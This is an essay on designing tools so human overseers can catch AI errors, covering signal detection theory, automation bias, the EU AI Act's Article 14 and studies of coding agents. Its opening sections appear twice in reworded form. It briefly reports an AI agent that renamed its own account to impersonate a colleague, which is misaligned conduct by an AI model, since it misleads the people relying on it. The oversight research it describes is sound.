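# Designing interfaces and automation so that people can detect AI errors

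## What it takes for a person to catch an AI error

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning a person to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Legislators and companies rely on oversight where a mistake could injure someone or deprive them of a job or a loan, but the people overseeing these systems often miss errors. This is partly because of their tools, which determine what they see on the screen, when they see it and what they can do about it. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before current AI systems existed, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

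*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with a radiologist on a night shift whose hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. For each scan, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Suppose it gives a low score and no highlights to a scan that contains a small fresh bleed. As the overseer, the radiologist faces a silent error, one that triggers no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. To catch it, she has to open the images despite the reassuring score, see a faint bright patch, recognise it as blood rather than harmless calcium, and overrule the tool in time for the patient to benefit. She can fail at any of these steps, and an interface change that helps with one may not help with the others.

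### What counts as oversight

In the summer of 2025, about thirty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what human oversight is and what makes it effective. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Gaube and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the seminar, made this definition more precise. They describe oversight as deliberate, so someone must be assigned to it and trained for it. Several people or organisations may share the work, and they may intervene on the basis of professional judgement, established criteria or the law. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less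 severe.

A person's presence alone does not meet that last test. *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes a court case about a bank whose staff systematically relied on a credit score and never contested it. The court held that their intervention was not meaningful because the score had in effect become the decision. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise warned that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve the outcome.

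Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control once the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. The next is error detection, where the person must notice that an output is inadequate even though the system shows no sign of a problem. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the pair outperforms either one alone. The radiologist's problem is mainly error detection, but it also involves some synergy, because a radiologist who overruled every low score would catch the bleed without distinguishing bad outputs from good ones.

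A safety officer who tracks the tool's miss rate from month to month, rather than reviewing individual cases, also fits the definition of an overseer, and may detect a problem that no radiologist can. If a new scanner makes the tool slightly worse, each extra miss looks like bad luck to the doctor who finds it, and the pattern shows only in the monthly figures.

### Seeing the error

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, meaning any observable information that bears on whether an output is wrong. They name three preconditions for the search to succeed.

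The cue must be available. It can be a confidence estimate, a broken rule of the field, a mismatch between the output and an outside benchmark, or a sign that the system is working on material unlike its training data. Cues are less available when they are hidden, arrive late or are scattered across several programs. A cue that appears a second before the harm is of little use. Our radiologist has the best cue, the images, but she would have had nothing to find if the hospital's software had sent her only the cases with high scores.

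The overseer must also notice the cue that points to the error. Poor layout, too little viewing time, tiredness, weak training and too much information all make this harder. A log of everything an AI agent did makes every cue available, but the important one may be a single line among thousands.

Last, the overseer must interpret the cue correctly, judging how likely and how serious a fault is. This judgement depends partly on the person's prior beliefs and on the consequences they expect if they object mistakenly. Clear standards for what counts as a fault help, and so does feedback on how earlier cases turned out. Such feedback is often scarce. For example, a radiologist who passes a scan with a missed bleed may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital.

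A person can catch an error only if all three conditions hold, so a designer who misjudges which one is missing will fix the wrong problem. Larger type cannot help if the system never recorded the information, and a full explanation of the score does nothing for someone who has no time to read it. Gaube and colleagues turn their framework into a template for documenting oversight, which the next section uses.

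### Being able to act on it

Even if the radiologist sees the bleed and knows what it is, she still needs the means to act. Gaube and colleagues divide these means into the overseer's own capability (authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues) and the feasibility of the intervention. Feasibility depends on how much effort the intervention takes, what it costs, how urgent it is and what damage a wrong one could do. For example, overruling the tool is less feasible on a busy night if it then requires a written justification instead of the usual single click, even though the button is the same.

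An earlier, philosophical paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person has causal power, meaning their actions can change the system or its effects. They have epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the risk and what would reduce it. They have self-control, meaning they can decide on a course of action and carry it through. And they have fitting intentions, meaning they want the risk to go down. The paper warns against "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that malfunctions or raising objections that the workplace disregards by default.

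Sterz and colleagues also note that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. An organisation can give someone the title of overseer without the knowledge or power the role requires, then blame that person when harm occurs. By the paper's argument, such a person would lack what makes blame appropriate, and Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement as an illusion of human control. An on-screen warning may therefore make the overseer's position worse if the designer provides no usable way to act on it.

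### Telling good outputs from bad, and being ready to object

Suppose a hospital tries a new interface and its radiologists now catch more of the AI tool's errors. They may have become better at recognising errors, or they may be objecting more often to all outputs, good and bad. These two changes call for different responses, but counting caught errors cannot distinguish between them.

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the mid-twentieth century for tasks in which a person must decide from noisy evidence whether something is there. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for oversight, with flawed outputs as the signal. Each output gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, from very weak to very strong. Flawed outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound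 outputs seem more wrong than some flawed ones. The overseer, knowingly or not, sets a threshold and flags any output whose impression of wrongness exceeds it.

Two measured rates describe the result. H, the hit rate, is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. From these come sensitivity and criterion, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

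d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, counted in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression that flawed outputs make and the average impression that sound ones make. A d′ of 0 means the overseer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c is "conservative", meaning the overseer wants a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c is "liberal".

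In this example with invented numbers, the same radiologists review 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, once with interface A and once with interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| H, flawed outputs flagged | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| F, sound outputs flagged | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Errors missed, out of 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Needless flags, out of 900 | 90 | 198 |
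| Share of all flags that are right | 44% | 30% |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 88% | 79% |

d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28) for A and 1.04 − (−0.77) for B, or about 1.81 for both. The radiologists therefore tell good outputs from bad equally well with either one, and B only makes them readier to object. A memo asking staff to challenge the tool more might have had the same effect. Counting only missed errors would make B look twice as good, while counting correct judgements would favour A. An interface that improved discrimination would raise H without raising F. If H were 0.85 and F stayed at 0.10, d′ would be 2.32.

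B may still be the right choice. It prevents 15 misses but adds 108 needless flags, so it is better whenever a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless flag, which is surely true for a brain haemorrhage. But the choice also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, B would prevent 1.5 misses and add about 119 needless flags, so a miss would have to be some 79 times as harmful. The best criterion for a tool therefore changes as the tool improves, even if the overseer's eyesight and the images stay the same.

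The usual formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a memory test to show that, under this assumption, two people with the same d′ of 2.0 can score 84 and 74 percent correct only because they set different thresholds. Real data may fit the assumption badly. The theory also assumes that each output is either flawed or sound and that somebody can find out which.

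That second requirement causes problems when the error is unfairness. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs among the errors to detect, and accept that the analyst must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) repeats an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system selects women at a rate of 0.30 and men at a rate of 0.40, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. With ten candidates of each sex, the system would invite three women and four men. The overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness, but it is weak, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. Whether the difference is an error also depends on whether the overseer applies the standard set by the company that built the system or their own. Two overseers with the same sensitivity and the same criterion may therefore disagree because they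 define unfairness differently.

### Why watching fails

Research on automation has found several ways in which capable, well-meaning people monitoring a system stop catching errors. The Dagstuhl participants who worked on human factors called their subject "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and the oldest part of it concerns vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, drew on wartime and post-war vigilance research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) to argue that even a highly motivated person can do this for only about half an hour. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. They classify this as a problem of self-control, which I think is right for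 design purposes, because telling the overseer to concentrate will not help if no normal person could stay attentive.

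## What it takes for a person to catch an AI error

Human oversight of an AI system means having a person watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Legislators and companies rely on oversight where a mistake could injure someone or deprive them of a job or a loan, but the people overseeing these systems often miss errors. This is partly because of what their screens show, when they show it and what they let the person do about it. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before current AI systems existed, and much of what they learned applies to these systems.

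*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how oversight works with a radiologist on a night shift whose hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. For each scan, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. In a hypothetical case in this setting, a scan that contains a small fresh bleed gets a low score and no highlights. As the overseer, the radiologist faces a silent error, meaning one that triggers no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. To catch it, she has to open the images despite the reassuring score, see a faint bright patch, recognise it as blood rather than harmless calcium, and overrule the tool in time for the patient to benefit. She can fail at any of these steps, and an interface change that helps with one may not help with the others.

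### What counts as oversight

In the summer of 2025, about thirty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out what human oversight is and what makes it effective. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. Gaube and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the seminar, kept that core but added that oversight is deliberate, so someone must be assigned to it and trained for it. In their definition, several people or organisations may share the work, and overseers may intervene on the basis of professional judgement, established criteria or the law. They consider oversight effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

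A person's presence alone does not meet that last test. CNIL's *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, describes a court case about a bank whose staff systematically relied on a credit score and never contested it. The court held that their intervention was not meaningful, since the score had in effect become the decision. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, likewise warned that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve the outcome.

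Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control once the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must notice that an output is inadequate while the system carries on as normal. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone so reliably that the pair outperforms either one alone. The radiologist's problem is mainly error detection, but it also requires some of the selectivity of synergy, because a radiologist who overruled every low score would catch the bleed but also reject the scores that were correct.

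A safety officer who tracks the tool's miss rate from month to month, rather than checking individual cases, also fits the definition of an overseer and may notice a problem that no radiologist can. If a new scanner makes the tool slightly worse, each extra miss looks like chance to the doctor who finds it, and the pattern is visible only in the monthly figures.

### Seeing the error

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, meaning any observable information that bears on whether an output is wrong. They name three preconditions for the search to succeed.

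The cue must be available. It can be a confidence estimate, an output that breaks a rule of the field, a mismatch between the output and an outside benchmark, or a sign that the input is unlike the system's training data. Cues are harder to use when they are hidden, scattered across several programs or delayed, and one that appears a second before the harm is of little use. The radiologist has the best cue, the images themselves. If the hospital's software had sent her only the cases with high scores, she could not have caught errors in the rest.

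The overseer must also notice the cue. Poor layout, too little viewing time, lapses of attention and weak training all make this harder, and so does too much information. A log that records everything an AI agent did makes every cue available, but the overseer may miss the important one if it is on line 4,000.

Last, the overseer must interpret the cue correctly, judging how likely and how serious a fault is. This judgement depends on their prior beliefs and on what they think would happen if they objected mistakenly. Clear standards for what counts as a fault and feedback on how earlier cases turned out both help. But such feedback can be scarce. For example, a radiologist who clears a scan that shows a bleed may never hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital.

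All three conditions must hold for a person to catch an error, so a designer who misjudges which one has failed will work on the wrong problem. For example, larger type doesn't help if the system never recorded the information, and a full explanation of the score doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting these conditions, which the next section uses.

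### Being able to act on it

Even if the radiologist sees the bleed and knows what it is, she still needs the means to act. Gaube and colleagues divide these into the overseer's capability (authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with colleagues) and the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on the effort and cost involved, how urgent it is, and what damage a wrong intervention could do. For example, if the interface requires a written justification to overrule the tool, doing so is less feasible on a busy night than on a quiet one.

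Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more philosophical account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person can change the system or its effects (causal power), knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it (epistemic access), can decide on a course of action and carry it through (self-control), and wants the risk to go down (fitting intentions). The paper warns against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, as when a stop button malfunctions or a workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default.

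Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An organisation can give someone the title of overseer without the knowledge or power the role requires, and then blame that person for harm. By Sterz and colleagues' account, that person would not be responsible, and Gaube and colleagues call the same arrangement an illusion of human control. An on-screen warning that the overseer cannot act on may therefore leave them worse off than no warning.

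### Telling good outputs from bad, and being ready to object

Counting the errors people catch is not enough to tell whether they have become better at recognising errors. If radiologists catch more of an AI tool's errors after their hospital tries a new interface, they may simply be objecting more often, to good outputs as well as bad.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for oversight. Psychologists developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century for tasks in which a person must decide from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. In oversight, the signal is a flawed output. Each output seems wrong to the overseer to some degree. Flawed outputs seem more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap because some good outputs look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The overseer, knowingly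 or not, sets a threshold and flags any output that exceeds it.

Two measured rates describe the result. H, the hit rate, is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags. From these come sensitivity and criterion, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

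c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, counted in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and sound outputs make. A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c is "conservative", meaning the overseer wants a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c is "liberal".

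In an example with invented numbers, the same radiologists review 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, once with interface A and once with interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| H (share of flawed outputs flagged) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| F (share of sound outputs flagged) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, c | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Errors missed, out of 100 | 30 | 15 |
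| Needless flags, out of 900 | 90 | 198 |
| Share of all flags that are right | 44% | 30% |
| Share of all judgements that are right | 88% | 79% |

d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28) for A and 1.04 − (−0.77) for B, which both come to about 1.81. The radiologists therefore tell good outputs from bad equally well with both, and B has only made them readier to object. As a result, they miss half as many errors with B but make more correct judgements with A. The hospital could perhaps have got the same effect from a memo asking staff to challenge the tool more. An interface that improved discrimination could raise H without raising F. With H at 0.85 and F still at 0.10, d′ would be 2.32.

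B may still be the right choice. It prevents 15 misses but adds 108 needless flags, so it is better whenever a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless flag, which is very likely true of a missed brain haemorrhage. This depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, B would prevent 1.5 misses and add about 119 needless flags, so a miss would have to be about 79 times as harmful. The best criterion therefore changes as the tool improves, even if the overseer's eyesight and the images stay the same.

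The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, but real data may fit this assumption badly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a memory test to show that, under this assumption, two people can score 84 and 74 percent correct but have the same d′ of 2.0, differing only in where they put the threshold. The theory also assumes that each output is either flawed or sound and that somebody can find out which.

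Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs among the errors to detect, but accept that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example that Langer and colleagues also use, in which a hiring system selects women at a rate of 0.30 and men at a rate of 0.40, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. With ten candidates of each sex, that is three women and four men invited, and one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. The overseer therefore has only weak numerical evidence of unfairness, and whether it amounts to an error depends on whether the provider's standard or the overseer's own applies. Two overseers who disagree here may be equally perceptive and equally ready to object, but have different views of what counts as unfair.

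### Why watching fails

Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar described the human side of AI oversight as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". The oldest part is vigilance, the ability to keep attending to a source on which very little happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, put the limit at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. Sterz and colleagues give the modern example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. They classify this as a loss of self-control, in their special sense of the term. This classification helps designers see that telling people to concentrate will not work if no normal person could stay attentive.

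Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. A doctor may treat a bleed that is not there because the tool reported one, or leave a real one untreated because the tool reported nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Image classifiers have improved greatly since then, but greater accuracy does not remove the hazard, because the remaining errors are mixed in with more correct answers. In signal detection terms, the recommendation can do harm in two ways. An overseer who studies the images as carefully as ever, but also takes the tool's negative result as reassurance, will want more evidence before objecting. One who reads the result and skips the images loses sensitivity as well.

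Complacency starts with a good track record. Someone who has seen an AI tool get several hundred scans right checks the next one less closely, particularly with other work waiting. Some of this is sensible, because re-reading correct results takes time from other patients. But people learn how much to check from common cases, and a system may fail mostly in uncommon ones. Employers can make complacency worse. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

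In the out-of-the-loop problem, a person who has not been doing a task loses situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this. People also lose manual skill and working knowledge when they don't use them.

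Bainbridge used these observations to make an argument that still shapes the field. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. When the system fails, the situation is probably unusual and requires more skill than average from someone who has had less practice than before. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

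She was writing about continuous processes such as chemical plants, so some of her points apply less well to other work. Somebody who reviews AI-written code or letters may meet errors every hour and can stop to think, so the half-hour limit matters less for them. Her argument about skill still applies, and so does the oddity, noted by Sterz and colleagues, that the people whose imperfections an AI system is meant to overcome end up supervising it. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors, and they call the research as a whole mixed, so design may make a difference.

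### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, makes such design a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements match the conditions for monitoring and intervention fairly closely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest goal, since a person can know about the bias and still follow a wrong score. The duty to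 enable that awareness falls on the provider, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, but the overseer usually works for the organisation that deploys the system.

These requirements are not yet binding. Article 14 was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). According to the regulation's recitals, technical standards and preparation by national authorities were running late. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Commission's page, which marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, marks none in Article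 14.

The delay gives the standards bodies time to settle what "effectively" means. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check it. An auditor can use a checklist (there is a stop button, the overseer has heard about automation bias), which is cheap, but the auditor may learn little about whether anyone catches errors. Or the provider can run studies with real overseers and flawed outputs, which are slow, expensive and hard to transfer from one workplace to another. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

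## Listing the errors and the signs that reveal them

The first step in designing an overseer's tools is to list the errors they are supposed to catch, along with the cue that would reveal each one. A designer who starts with the screen can easily end up displaying whatever the system already produces, such as a confidence score, without knowing which errors this leaves hidden.

Engineers have long made similar lists for machines. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list each way a part can fail, its causes, its effects and how someone would notice it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this method to AI.

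### Finding the errors

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, which helps designers look beyond wrong answers. A component can fail, for example by making a wrong prediction. If an agent relies on an outdated memory or skips a check, its working loop can fail even though each output seems plausible. An agent can also exceed its authority. Finally, a group of agents or the organisation around them can fail as a whole. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. A list of faulty parts would omit this error because nothing has broken, but the date on the procedure would reveal it.

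Another way to find errors is to apply the same set of questions to every exchange between person and machine, as *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) does. One question is whether the user plans to use the output as the designer intended. A hiring manager who uses an interview score to set salaries would fail that test even if the score were accurate.

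The list also needs a rule for what counts as one error. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups incidents if the same concrete measure could detect or prevent them all. This rule also works well for grouping errors by their cues. If software transcribes a job interview badly because of a cheap microphone or a passing lorry, an audio-quality warning would catch both errors, so they share a row. If it mishears an accent on a clear recording, that error needs its own row because the warning would not appear.

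### Judging which errors matter

Designers will want to start with the worst errors, but people judge an AI system's errors by more than how well it did its assigned task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. Participants saw image sequences of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on those an AI had supposedly detected, and rated how well the AI had done from 0 to 100. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the errors.

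In the first experiment, participants gave the AI an average rating of 95 for perfect detection, 66 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight. In the second experiment, they gave it 79 for false alarms and 65 for misses. But the position of the missed person mattered most. In the first experiment, when the AI missed someone hard to see, participants gave it 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 if the person was far away and off the tracks. An instruction video had told them that the AI could not judge danger and only had to detect people.

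Participants seem to have rated the AI as if its job were to prevent collisions. That is a sensible way to decide which errors to work on first, but a poor way to assess a detector, because the same weakness may cause a harmless miss in one case and a fatal one in another. The list should therefore record what the component got wrong separately from how much harm would follow. It should also give each error its own row, since an overall rating can obscure the effect of one error when there is another. A false alarm lowered the rating of an otherwise perfect AI by about 16 points in the second experiment, but by only about 6 in the third, where the AI had also missed someone.

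Müller notes that railway or AI experts might judge differently, and that people who were hard to see also tended to be further from danger. Participants saw the original image beside the highlighted one, so the experiments show how people weigh errors, not whether they would notice them at work.

### What to record about each cue

For each error, the designer writes down the sign that would reveal it, where the sign comes from, whether it is independent of the model, how soon it appears, who can read it and what that person can do about the error.

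Independent cues matter because a cue that comes from the model may be wrong for the same reason as the output. Gaube and colleagues discuss automated insulin pumps, which adjust the dose using a glucose sensor. If the sensor reading is wrong, the glucose figure, trend arrow and predicted level on the display may all be wrong too. The patient's shakiness and a finger-prick blood test do not depend on the sensor.

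Agreement from a second AI model is weak evidence that an output is right, because both models may make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Shared errors also limit AI checkers, which may miss mistakes they would make themselves.

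For each error, the list needs to record both when the sign first appears and when someone is likely to see it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The paper also describes a run from a separate collection, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question over the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person watching would have had plenty of time to step in, but would have needed a reason to look at the relevant lines of the record.

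The last entry, what the person can do, needs care. In the same study, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, an overseer with only an undo button could not have fixed the fault, because it was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures are rough because an AI model did the annotation and many of the agent systems are now old.

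### Single errors and errors visible only in aggregate

A missed bleed is visible in a single scan, but drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) and discrimination may show up only across many outputs, as in the safety officer's monthly figures. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, where someone checks and corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns over days or weeks. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce laws and contracts.

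Cues that depend on aggregate data can take months to appear. Consider again a hiring system that selects women at a rate of 0.30 and men at a rate of 0.40. With n applicants of each sex, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) is √(0.45/n). With ten of each, it is 0.21, about twice the gap. The gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only with about 180 of each. If an employer assessed 20 women and 20 men a month (an invented number), that would take nine months. The employer could detect the gap sooner by pooling data from several offices or testing the system on prepared applications, but not by reviewing each application more carefully.

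Both single-case and aggregate errors can be silent or visible. A crash is a visible failure in a single case. Drift is an aggregate fault that stays silent unless something reveals it, such as an alert on a dashboard.

### The oversight template, filled in for hiring

Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight has three parts. The task layer describes the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer describes the overseers' task, technology, personnel and organisation, separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The process part records how each group of overseers monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds showed that two designated overseers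 might each leave the work to the other.

In that case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite, but can ignore them. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The manager has a tool that warns about audio quality and transcription errors, and a technician has a dashboard of performance and fairness measures. Compliance officers assess whether reported problems are unfair.

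The template has separate sections for the system's known failure modes and the overseers' signals, so a team can complete both and still leave a failure without a signal. The table below matches the failures to signals. The errors involving audio, accents and group scores come from the case, and the rest follow from how the system works.

| Error | Cue and its source | Independent of the AI? | How soon | Who can read it and what they can do |
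|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system gives no score | Blank field on the screen | Yes | At once | Manager assesses the applicant unaided |
| Noise spoils the transcript and lowers the score | Audio-quality warning; the recording | Yes | Before the invitation decision | Manager ignores the score and assesses the applicant unaided |
| The software mishears an accent on a clear recording | Mismatch between transcript and recording | Yes, if a person listens | Before the decision, if a person listens | Manager ignores the score and assesses the applicant unaided |
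| Non-native speakers score too low as a group | Gap between groups on the dashboard, checked against human ratings of the same interviews | The human ratings are; the gap is not | Weeks or months | Technician stops the system; compliance officer judges fairness |
| Scores become less accurate as jobs change | Shifting scores on the dashboard; later, the work of those hired | The work is; the scores are not | Weeks for scores, months or years for work | Technician stops the system |
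| The AI undervalues a strength that managers also undervalue | None in normal use | – | Never | Nobody |

The noise and accent rows need different tools. A program can measure noise from the sound alone, but measuring the share of words that the software gets wrong requires a correct transcript, which nobody has for a new applicant. A live warning must therefore estimate the error rate, and if the estimate relies on the transcription model's own confidence scores, it will miss words that the model got wrong with high confidence. The manager needs a quick way to play the recording alongside the transcript and enough time to do so.

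### What people check when the output looks fine

A cue that the overseer has to look for, such as a misheard word in a recording, is easy to list in a table, but people may not find it in practice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents that write code. It began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. Some kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, and several realised this only when something went visibly wrong, such as when one found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

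The main study had 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct in one task, silently defective in another and visibly defective in the third. Silently defective solutions passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work, while visibly defective ones failed them and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

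Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The rate ranged from 8 percent for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 75 percent for one that ignored refunds. It also rose with self-rated skill, from 17 percent among the six beginners to 57 percent among the seven advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures. The study's design partly explains this contrast, because participants could not submit work that failed the checks.

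Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so they did not miss the silent defects through idleness. But in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, obtained evidence that exposed the defect in 35, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more by other routes. For example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the refund defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

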